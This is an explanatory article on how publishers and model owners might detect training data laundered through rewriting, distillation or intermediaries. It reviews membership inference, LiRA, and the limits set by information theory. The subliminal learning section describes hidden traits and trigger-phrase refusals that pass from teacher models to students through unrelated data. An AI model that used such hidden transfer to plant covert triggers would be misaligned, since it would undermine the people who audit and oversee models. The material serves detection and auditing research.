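# Detecting training data laundered through distillation and synthetic data

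## What is laundered training data, and what would detecting it mean?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, which their developers seldom list in full. Data laundering means passing data through a rewriting step, another model, or an intermediary so that the finished model no longer shows where the data came from. Detection researchers try to establish the origin afterwards, mostly by querying the finished model and measuring how it responds to particular texts.

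Suppose a newspaper publisher has an archive of 200,000 articles. A developer copies the archive, has a language model rewrite every article in another style while keeping the facts, and trains a new model only on the rewrites. The publisher grows suspicious and runs the usual check. Models tend to predict text from their training set better than similar text from elsewhere, so the publisher feeds its articles to the new model and looks for unusually confident predictions. It finds none, because the model never trained on those sentences. The developer can then say that the training set contained none of the publisher's articles, which is true in the narrowest sense.

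Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this case in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, with Wikipedia articles as the archive and GPT-4o as the rewriter. The standard checks on the originals did little better than guessing. They use "data laundering" only for rewriting, but others have used the term more broadly since at least September 2022, the date *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) gives for Andy Baio's article "AI Data Laundering", on academic and nonprofit researchers who shield technology companies from accountability. The broader sense is more useful because the publisher has much the same trouble however the articles reached the model.

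### Teachers and students

Many of those ways involve distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs, probabilities or judgements of another (the teacher). What a tester could later hope to find varies a good deal with what the student receives.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Classical distillation trains the student to match all of these probabilities. Write c for the text so far, q(a | c) for the teacher's probability that the next token is a, and π(a | c) for the student's. The student then minimises

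loss = −Σₐ q(a | c) · log π(a | c)

which is smallest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives 70% to "rose", 20% to "climbed" and 10% to "soared", the student learns something about three words from a single position, including two that the teacher would probably not have written there. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which in practice means having its weights or an interface that returns them.

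A developer who can see only the teacher's text output can collect its answers to a large set of prompts and train the student on them as though people had written them. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach when the teacher is proprietary, as GPT-5 and Claude are.

Either way, the student practises continuing someone else's text, but in use it has to continue its own. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write first. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a mistake halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it is no help from that point on. The developer instead queries the teacher on the student's faulty text, typically for its next-token probabilities.

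A student can also learn from a single score per answer. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a discriminator model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator could not tell apart from the teacher's. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat answers. This makes detection harder because the student is rewarded for text it wrote itself. A tester who searches that text for the teacher's sentences may find none, even though the teacher's answers determined the reward.

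### Four routes

The publisher's case is an example of laundering by rewriting. Rewriting produces synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates, often from real documents used as seeds. Synthetic data is laundered when the seeds belong to someone else and the rewriting hides that. Fast Company Middle East's *Synthetic data is the new AI gold rush* reports that critics call the whole practice data laundering and that creators see it as a copyright smokescreen, but this is too broad, because many developers own or license their seed documents or use none.

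A developer can also train a teacher model on the archive, have it answer questions, and train the student only on the answers. No document in the student's training set then corresponds to any article. How much of the archive gets through depends on the questions. The teacher may reproduce half a column when asked about a town's politics, but the archive contributes almost nothing to its answers about algebra. The developer can repeat this step over several generations of models. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that recursive training makes it harder for a copyright plaintiff to show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the output is substantially similar to it, as the plaintiff must.

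Buying text from an intermediary hides where it came from but leaves the text itself unchanged. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI company Perplexity and three others in a New York federal court. According to PBS News' *Reddit sues AI company over alleged industrial-scale scraping of its users' comments* (2025), the others included SerpApi, a Texas startup that lists Perplexity as a customer, and the Lithuanian data-scraping company Oxylabs. Reddit alleges that these firms harvested its users' posts from Google's search results and passed them on to Perplexity, which has no Reddit licence. According to TechInformed's *Reddit sues Perplexity alleging large-scale data scraping*, Reddit says it set a trap by publishing a post that only Google's crawler could see, and that the post turned up in Perplexity's results within hours. This is good evidence of the path the data took but weak evidence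 of training, because a system that shows a post within hours has almost certainly looked it up rather than learned it. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported that a judge let the case proceed in the summer of 2026.

Finally, a developer can pick up AI output from the open web without intending to launder anything. People post chatbot answers on forums and in code repositories, and a crawler collects them. The next model then trains on the output of a teacher, along with whatever that teacher passed on from its own training data, without any account to trace or contract to breach. This route matters mostly to developers accused of laundering, because a model may carry traces of a teacher its developer never queried.

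### Two questions about origin

Data provenance concerns which documents or datasets a model was trained on, directly or indirectly. Teacher provenance concerns which other models' outputs it was trained on. People often confuse the two, but establishing one does not establish the other.

Even if a tester proves that a student learned from a teacher trained on the publisher's archive, the student may contain nothing from the archive if the developer asked the teacher only for computer code. If the tester instead proves that the archive reached the student, the route is still unknown. The articles could have come straight from the publisher's website, from a licensed copy, from a rewrite, or through any of several teachers.

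In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) fine-tuned two groups of models on questions from the same set. One group learned to reproduce a teacher's worked reasoning, and the other learned only the reference answers. The groups are equivalent in terms of data provenance because both used the question set, but Chen and Du's test picks out the group that learned from a teacher.

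*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that candidate teachers may in practice be distilled from each other, so a student that resembles one may owe the resemblance to another. The paper also finds it quite difficult to determine in absolute terms whether any teacher was involved. It is easier to compare a model with an earlier checkpoint of itself and look for signs of a teacher in what changed. Both problems make it harder to check the claim by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work*, that the company trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model "with absolutely zero distillation." An outsider can test for named teachers one at a time but not for every possible teacher, and model-generated text from the open web could make the claim false without Microsoft knowing.

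A related question is whether a model's weights were derived from another model's by fine-tuning or compression. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) rightly separates this from the question of which teacher wrote the training responses, since a student can learn from a teacher without inheriting any of its parameters.

Newspapers and AI companies need different kinds of provenance. According to Gizmodo, on one Wednesday in 2026, publishers with close to 400 local and regional newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over articles scraped for training, and news outlets reported Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba had trained a model on Claude's answers. The newspapers need data provenance, but they have little evidence to work with. French press publishers told their country's competition authority that they were very often unable to verify whether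 Google had used their work to train Gemini, according to *Copyright Infringement Issues and Mitigations in Data for Training Generative AI*. Anthropic needs teacher provenance, to establish whether Alibaba's model was trained on Claude's answers. A ranking of likely teachers would not be enough, because an accusation requires a known error rate.

People who maintain benchmarks (the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models) also need data provenance, because a model that trained on the questions gets an inflated score. They can tolerate more false alarms than a court can, since the remedy is to replace some questions.

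Regulators may need both answers and attach very different consequences to them. Klaassen (2026) points out in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing and a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on American models' outputs. Finding that a model was trained on a particular teacher's outputs does not by itself establish wrongdoing. In its memo on distillation, as Gizmodo describes it, the White House objects to industrial-scale campaigns but accepts the routine practice of training small models on larger ones.

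### What the tester can reach

A tester with open-weight access has the model's weights and can run it on any text. A tester with black-box access can query the model but cannot see its weights. Some black-box interfaces also return token probabilities, which most tests need because they rely on the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a given text. Nobody can compute the loss from generated text alone. Papers define black-box access differently. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) counts token probabilities as part of it, while *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) calls that grey-box access and notes that the leading commercial models expose little or no such information.

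Lau and colleagues tried to detect training data using only a model's output. They give the model the beginning of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, once with related documents placed in front and once without. The extra context tends to help on unfamiliar text and to interfere on memorised text. The method worked well on open models with known training data. It did not give clear answers on five commercial models, and it failed completely for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which mostly replied in the voice of an assistant and produced the expected token at about 1% of positions. It also needs an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply, a feature some providers have already withdrawn. Lau and colleagues conclude that black-box evidence alone cannot prove the use of specific data.

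A tester also needs a standard of comparison. Held-out data is similar to the suspect data but known not to have been in training, such as articles the publisher wrote after the model's release. A reference model is one that the tester believes never trained on the data in question or the teacher's outputs. The publisher can usually supply its originals and some held-out articles, but never sees the developer's training corpus. The owner of a teacher is in a better position because it has the teacher itself and perhaps logs of who queried it. But watermarks and query monitoring have to be in place before the copying starts, as *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* stresses, so they cannot help if the owner becomes suspicious only after the other model comes out.

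### How much a flag is worth

Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole dataset, by pooling weak evidence from many examples. A third approach uses watermarking, in which a model's owner biases the model's word choices in a way that a later test can measure. Radioactivity is the detectable trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it.

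All of these end in a number, and the tester has to decide how large a number would be surprising from an innocent model. The p-value expresses this: it is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is innocent. Chen and Du obtain theirs by counting. They train M innocent models, score each for its resemblance to the teacher, and compute

p = (1 + number of innocent models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1)

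With 50 models that did not copy, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, however blatant the copying in the suspect model. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 such models, each trained separately.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that a test flags. Flagging every suspect with a p-value below 0.01 sets the FPR at about 1%, provided that the innocent models used for comparison resemble the real innocent suspects. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of guilty cases that the test flags. The TPR means little without the FPR, because a test that flags everything has a TPR of 100%.

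Many papers lead with the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is guessing. In the Wikipedia experiment, the AUC of the plain loss test fell from 1.000 to 0.539 once the model had trained on rewrites. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, while an accuser uses a strict one. An earlier test that uses token probabilities has a slightly higher AUC than Lau and colleagues' test, 0.961 against 0.952, but at 5% FPR it catches 70% of the contaminated datasets and theirs catches 89%. Chen and Du's signal, judged on one question at a time, has an AUC of 0.67 and a TPR of zero when no false positives are allowed. Summed over 500 questions, it separates the two groups of models perfectly. The conditions were favorable, since the tester knew questions from the suspect's training set and trained the comparison models by the suspect's own procedure.

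Even an excellent test can mislead when few of the suspect models were trained on laundered data. Suppose that 1 in 100 was, and that the test detects 80% of those. Out of 10,000 suspect models, 100 were trained on laundered data and 9,900 were not, and the test flags them as follows.

| FPR | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
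| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

Even at 1% FPR, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. The 5% row matters because many published results report the TPR at 5% FPR. The table also shows why a p-value just under 0.01 does not mean that the suspect has a 99% chance of being guilty.

Other evidence affects the probability of guilt more than a better test would. If an invoice or a server log had already put that probability at 50%, a positive result from the same test, at a 1% false positive rate, would be right about 99% of the time. Courts have so far relied on that kind of evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling on training with books, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions, without any technical analysis of how the model behaved.

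## How much of the original data reaches the student?

A publisher whose articles went through a teacher would like to know how much of them is left in the final model. Information theory puts an upper limit on the answer. Write D for the original data, T for the teacher trained on it, Q for everything the student receives from the teacher (text, and also probabilities or scores if the developer uses them), and S for the student. They form a chain:

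D → T → Q → S

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. It is zero when the two are independent. For any chain of this kind, the data processing inequality holds:

I(D;S) ≤ I(D;Q) ≤ I(D;T)

The student can't contain more information about the original data than the generated set does, and the generated set can't contain more than the teacher does.

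The information that T and Q together carry about D can be written as a sum in two ways. One is I(D;T) + I(D;Q | T), where the second term is what Q adds once T is known. That term is zero because Q depends on D only through T. The other is I(D;Q) + I(D;T | Q), where the second term can't be negative. The two sums are equal, so I(D;Q) ≤ I(D;T). The same argument with D, Q and S gives I(D;S) ≤ I(D;Q).

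The limit applies to every test that queries the student, because the test's result is the last link in the chain. Suppose the publisher thinks it 50–50 whether the teacher trained on its archive, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the generated set holds only 0.01 bits of information about the answer, no possible test on the student can be right more than about 56% of the time. With half a bit, the limit rises to about 89%.

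But the inequality sets no lower limit on how much information about the archive reaches the student. It holds for a student that reproduces its teacher exactly and loses nothing, and also for one trained on a single word repeated a million times, which learns nothing about the archive. So it supports neither a developer's claim that distillation has removed the articles nor a publisher's claim that something of them must remain.

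It also fails if the student saw D by another path. The student's base model may have pretrained on a web crawl that included the articles, or the developer may have used the publisher's headlines as prompts for the teacher. The student can then contain more information about the archive than the teacher's outputs do. This is probably normal for newspaper articles, since developers usually pretrain large models on web crawls. In the rewriting case, the rewriter reads the articles directly, so the chain is shorter, D → Q → S, and the limit is I(D;Q).

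### Test scores as a measuring device

Nobody can compute these quantities for a real language model, so researchers have used benchmarks as D, because a student's score roughly indicates how much of the test reached the student.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on the test questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. They then distilled each teacher into a student using 20,000 medical exam questions, so the student never saw a GPQA question. Their most striking student was a two-layer version of BERT, a small, old language model that normally has twelve layers. After ordinary training on the medical questions, it scored 25.8% on GPQA, about chance. After distillation from a two-layer teacher that had seen the test, it scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1.

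In control experiments, the researchers replaced the medical answer choices with random characters, and the student still reached 57%. With random characters in the questions too, it reached 49%. Its score fell close to chance, at 29%, only when every question and every answer consisted of one letter repeated. The researchers also chained five generations, with each student teaching the next. When training relied entirely on the teacher's outputs, the score fell only from 74.7% after one generation to 72.2% after five, although the inequality allows losses at every step.

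In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) tested how general this is on eight classification benchmarks. Training directly on the test set produced large gains. Distillation from a contaminated teacher produced consistently smaller gains, which were statistically significant on only two benchmarks. Most of the test items that became easier after distillation were not the ones that became easier after direct contamination. They conclude that distillation can be expected to work as a decontamination technique.

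I think most of the disagreement comes from what the student could have learned without the contaminated teacher.

The two-layer BERT had no scientific knowledge of its own, so any accuracy above 25% had to come from the teacher. On an ordinary classification task, a clean teacher and clean training data already give the student most of the accuracy it can reach, so a contaminated teacher can add little. This fits Luo and colleagues' results, in which laundering showed up mainly on benchmarks whose training examples differ from the test examples. When they widened that difference on two benchmarks where laundering had been negligible, its effect became more significant. The difference between medical exams and graduate science questions is also large.

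Search ranking shows the same pattern. In *Training on the Test Model*, Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) contaminated ranking teachers with test data that made up less than 0.1% of the training examples. One test collection consisted of medical queries about COVID-19, quite unlike the web searches in the rest of the training data. On that collection, a student that learned only the order in which the teacher ranked documents improved from 0.604 to 0.718, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the teacher was contaminated. On two collections of ordinary web searches, the same kind of student went from 0.698 to 0.715 and from 0.705 to 0.686.

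The similarity of teacher and student probably matters too. When Mansurov, Sakip and Aji replaced the two-layer BERT teacher with a twelve-layer one, the two-layer student's score fell from 73.9% to 59.4%. If the two-layer teacher and student started from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs, even on noise, could move its weights toward the teacher's. That would explain the random-character results, though the experiment doesn't establish it. They also distilled teachers that scored 100% on GPQA into Llama students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. These students scored only 32% to 39%, and the paper gives no score for them without laundering.

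Results on newer models are also modest. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA and trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated everyday instructions. The students gained 4.8 points on average. Students trained only on number sequences from the teachers gained 3.2 points. This is weak evidence, because most of the results come from a single training run, and a score of 26% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. In a control with the smallest Qwen model, number sequences from a clean teacher raised the score by 2.0 points and those from the contaminated teacher raised it by 3.5, a difference of three questions.

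The evidence is better on ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions. The same small model scored 57% after learning from the benchmark teacher's everyday answers and 49% after learning from the clean teacher's. But the benchmark teacher had trained only on ARC's official training questions, so the student gained skill at the task rather than leaked answers.

A test score is also a rough measure of I(D;S). A student whose accuracy doesn't change may still assign slightly different probabilities because of D, and a detection test can use those differences. A student can also gain from a teacher's probabilities without learning general patterns. In *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, small teacher networks memorised random pairings, which have no pattern to learn. Students trained on the teachers' outputs for some of the pairings got others right that they had never seen.

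### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The number-sequence experiments build on subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported and named in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher to love cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

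Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model but failed between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, if the two models start from the same weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction similar to the teacher's own training, whatever the outputs are about.

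Later work has made the effect look both more fragile and more general. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

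*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer with full fine-tuning, so the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA. The paper also tested the same-base condition, using small models released in versions with different initial weights or a different order of training data. For each pairing, it counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

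| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last row has more than three times as many such students as chance would plausibly produce. The effect therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it is small without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, in larger models, three animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

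Laundering disputes are about something closer to knowledge than simple animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary mathematical function, the output of a small neural network with random weights. No web page contains this function, so a student could learn it only through the teacher. They trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, after filtering out digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

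This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. A student that received only the sampled text explained none of the variation, although it did pick up the answer format. In terms of the chain, probabilities make I(D;Q) larger. Probabilities also mattered in the benchmark study with Qwen and Gemma, which trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase. Students that learned from sampled text refused such requests no more often than untrained models, but one that learned from probabilities refused 85.5% of them.

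An auditor therefore can't settle the question of provenance by reading the student's training set. Even if the set is complete and contains no sentence or topic from the archive, the teacher that wrote it may have trained on the archive and passed something on. Filtering Q by content removes what the filter can recognise, but the function experiment shows that other information can remain.

These experiments don't show that the archive itself reaches the student. A fondness for cats takes very few bits to encode compared with 200,000 articles, and none of the experiments recovered a passage of the teacher's training text from a student. A trait also doesn't identify its source, because the student could have picked up a fondness for cats from any teacher that has it, or from ordinary text about cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such a trait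 without the distillation data, but the method requires the base model and the student's LoRA update, and it doesn't identify the teacher. Traits also transfer only weakly between different base models, which matters because a company accused of copying a rival's model will often have built its own.

### Knowledge and evidence

Knowledge survives laundering if the student can do or answer something because D was in the chain, but evidence survives only if the student behaves differently from a model that learned the same thing elsewhere. If the publisher's archive and nine other newspapers all reported a mayor's resignation, the student may well know about it, but its answer would be almost no evidence that the archive was in the chain.

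*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) audits models for benchmark contamination by comparing their accuracy on the original test questions with their accuracy on paraphrases, since a model that memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. The audit flagged none of the clean control models and between 62% and 86% of the models in the contaminated groups it could detect. It systematically missed models that had trained on a paraphrased copy of the test, because their accuracy gap was close to zero or negative even though they had seen the content of the questions.

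Distillation can also substantially reduce memorisation when teacher and student are trained on different datasets, according to *Investigating Memorization in Language Models Trained via Knowledge Distillation* (2026). The reduction may not be complete, and Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation alone gives only limited protection against membership inference.

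Evidence can also reach the student without any useful knowledge, which is the idea behind watermarking a teacher's text. An archive can contain accidental marks that work the same way. Suppose one of the publisher's articles gives the wrong date for a council meeting, and no other newspaper made the same mistake. The date is useless to the student's users, but a student that repeats it probably learned it from that article, directly or through something derived from it. A rewriter told to keep the facts will usually keep the wrong date too, but a teacher that nobody asks about the meeting may never mention it.

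## Can membership inference show that a document was used?

Suppose the developer had skipped the rewriting and trained on the publisher's articles word for word. This is the easiest case for the publisher, since a teacher or a rewriter usually makes the traces of the articles even fainter. Membership inference was designed for this case. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, testing it on commercial classification services and on hospital discharge records. Researchers still call these tests attacks because finding out that a patient's record was in a hospital dataset reveals something private about the patient.

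### Scoring a single document

The simplest membership inference method is the loss test. Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the tester picks a threshold and flags every document whose loss falls below it. The test can flag documents the model never saw, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the loss test on an image classifier trained on half of a collection of pictures. The test correctly sorted 60% of the pictures into seen and unseen. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were training pictures, slightly worse than guessing. A low loss was therefore no evidence that the model had seen a picture. A high loss was good evidence that it had not, since none of the 1% of pictures with the highest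 loss were training pictures.

Reference-based scoring corrects for difficulty by subtracting the loss that a reference model gives the same text:

score(x) = loss of suspect on x − loss of reference model on x

A clearly negative score means the suspect model predicts the text better than expected. Here are two of the publisher's articles, with invented numbers.

| | Weather notice | Investigative column |
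|---|---|---|
| Loss under the suspect | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Loss under the reference model | 1.49 | 2.74 |
| Score | +0.01 | −0.14 |

A loss test with a threshold of 2.0 flags the weather notice and clears the column, but the scores suggest the opposite. However, one reference model isn't enough to tell whether the column's score of −0.14 is large, because two models that never saw the column would also differ somewhat on it.

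Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, measures that variation. The tester trains many shadow models, which imitate the suspect's design and training procedure, on random samples of similar data, so that about half of them see the column and half don't. The tester then records the column's loss under every shadow model and fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the losses from models that saw it and another to the losses from models that didn't. The result is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the suspect's own loss ℓ:

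Λ = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Suppose that shadow models trained on the column give it an average loss of 2.62 and those trained without it give 2.74, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The suspect's loss of 2.60 is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 2.8 from the second. That loss is therefore about 47 times as likely from a model that trained on the column, since e^(−0.4²/2) / e^(−2.8²/2) = e^3.84 ≈ 47. For the weather notice, suppose the averages are 1.47 and 1.49, with the same standard deviation. The suspect's loss of 1.50 then gives a ratio of 0.85, which is very slight evidence that it did not train on the notice.

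Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that takes less compute. It skips the models trained on the document and computes only a p-value, which is how often a model not trained on the document would have a loss this low. For the column, the p-value is 0.26%. The tester can train the offline models before knowing which documents to test.

LiRA helped most at the low false-positive rates that accusers need. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught 8.4% of the training pictures in the image experiment, while the loss test caught none. On a small GPT-2 language model trained on 20 passes through its Wikipedia text, LiRA caught 1.4% of the training examples and the loss test caught 0.1%, the same as flagging at random.

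### Results on large language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have a public training set with a proper held-out portion. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, and documents from the whole training mix, the loss test reached an AUC of 0.513 and reference-based scoring reached 0.558. No test exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code from GitHub. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly. A good reference model needs training data that is similar to the target model's but overlaps little with it, which is hard to find when every developer collects text from the same web.

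These tests used little compute, so a stronger one might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a scale no publisher could afford. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style shadow models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a web corpus. When the suspect model was trained for one pass over its data, with the usual ratio of data to parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 barely changed the result, so a shortage of shadow models was not the limit.

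An AUC of 0.7 gives only weak evidence about a single document. If every document's score followed the same two equally wide bell curves, one for documents used in training and one for the rest, the curves' centers would be about 0.74 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.4 in the column example. A typical training document would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and a test set to a 1% FPR would catch about 6% of the documents used.

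Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents it ranked as most likely to be members for one model, 713 had been in the training set, compared with about 500 expected from random picks. The prediction for a given document could also change when Hayes and colleagues retrained with the data in a different random order. A publisher examining one commercial model can't ask for a second training run to check for this.

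Commercial models have far more than 1 billion parameters. In the same experiments, the test worked better on larger models when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but this advantage disappeared when the data grew along with the model, as it does in practice. The results therefore give no strong reason to expect the test to work better on a frontier model.

### Why a single reading leaves little trace

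During pre-training, a model usually processes each document about once, so one article contributes to a single small adjustment of the weights, and all later adjustments come from other text. For one small model, Hayes and colleagues compared a single pass over the full dataset with two passes over half of it, keeping the total amount of text processed the same. The membership inference AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. For a larger model trained repeatedly on the same data, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

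Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the trace more directly. They inserted passages into a training corpus between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number at random for each passage, and trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The finished model had not memorised passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised passages from the last quarter more than those spread throughout. In the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a detectable difference in the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, while verbatim recall became detectable at 16 copies. Both corpora are small by commercial standards, since Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

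The publisher's articles may well have appeared more than once, through syndication and copying. Repetition makes the text easier to detect but makes it harder to tell which copy the developer used. Ordinary language also makes the source harder to identify, because documents share common phrases. Duan and colleagues found that, for Wikipedia documents the Pythia models had not trained on, about a third of all seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in the training set.

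*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. If the model predicts new text almost as well as its training text, the test can barely tell them apart.

Fine-tuning is different because the datasets are small and developers often go through them several times. The tester may also have an excellent reference model, the public base model. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use only the positions where the suspect's top guess is wrong, since both models tend to do well on the rest. At each of these positions, they measure how much the log-probability of the actual word rises or falls from the base model to the suspect. The score is the sum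 of the increases (P) divided by the sum of the decreases (N).

On GPT-2 models fine-tuned for three passes, this method caught between 39% and 83% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, depending on the dataset. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the share on the easiest dataset fell from 82.6% to 1.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it fell from 99.0% to 17.6%.

Jun and No (2026) show in *JUMP* how much of this success depends on having the earlier checkpoint. They tested two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The average AUC was 0.90 for one model and 0.94 for the other with the earlier checkpoint as reference, but 0.61 and 0.64 without it. So a publisher has a real chance against a company that fully fine-tuned a public model on the publisher's archive and exposes token probabilities, but a poor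 one against a company that pretrained its own model.

### Differences of date and topic

Some papers nevertheless report better results on pretrained models, including closed ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The test gives the model the beginning of a document, samples several continuations, and measures how much of the real remainder consists of word sequences that also occur in the continuations. On the WikiMIA benchmark, it reached an AUC of up to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier output-only test. GPT-4o was more resistant.

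WikiMIA labels Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as members and articles about events after 2023 as non-members. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5 trained on, so WikiMIA uses dates to infer membership, a weakness that Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge. A test can therefore score well by distinguishing old text from new.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how easy that is. Their "blind" methods look only at the documents, for instance by counting words or extracting dates, and never query the model. On all eight benchmarks they examined, a blind method beat the best published test. Four of the eight appear below.

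| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers from the months before and after a cutoff | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last benchmark was meant to remove the problem by narrowing the gap to one month. Even so, papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from a particular conference template. Das and colleagues' results mean that high scores on these benchmarks are not evidence that the published tests detect anything beyond dates and topics, though the results don't prove that the tests detect nothing else. Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing each model's training documents at random, and their AUCs are correspondingly lower.

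The publisher would have the same problem. Its most convenient held-out data are the articles it published after the model's release, which mention new people and events. The suspect model would probably predict the older articles better even if it had never trained on any of them.

### The innocent model that nobody can train

A court would also want to know how often the test gives a positive result when the developer didn't use the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no one can estimate this false-positive rate for a large commercial model. The tester would have to train models in the same way but without the article, and the publisher doesn't know the developer's corpus or training procedure and couldn't afford the training if it did.

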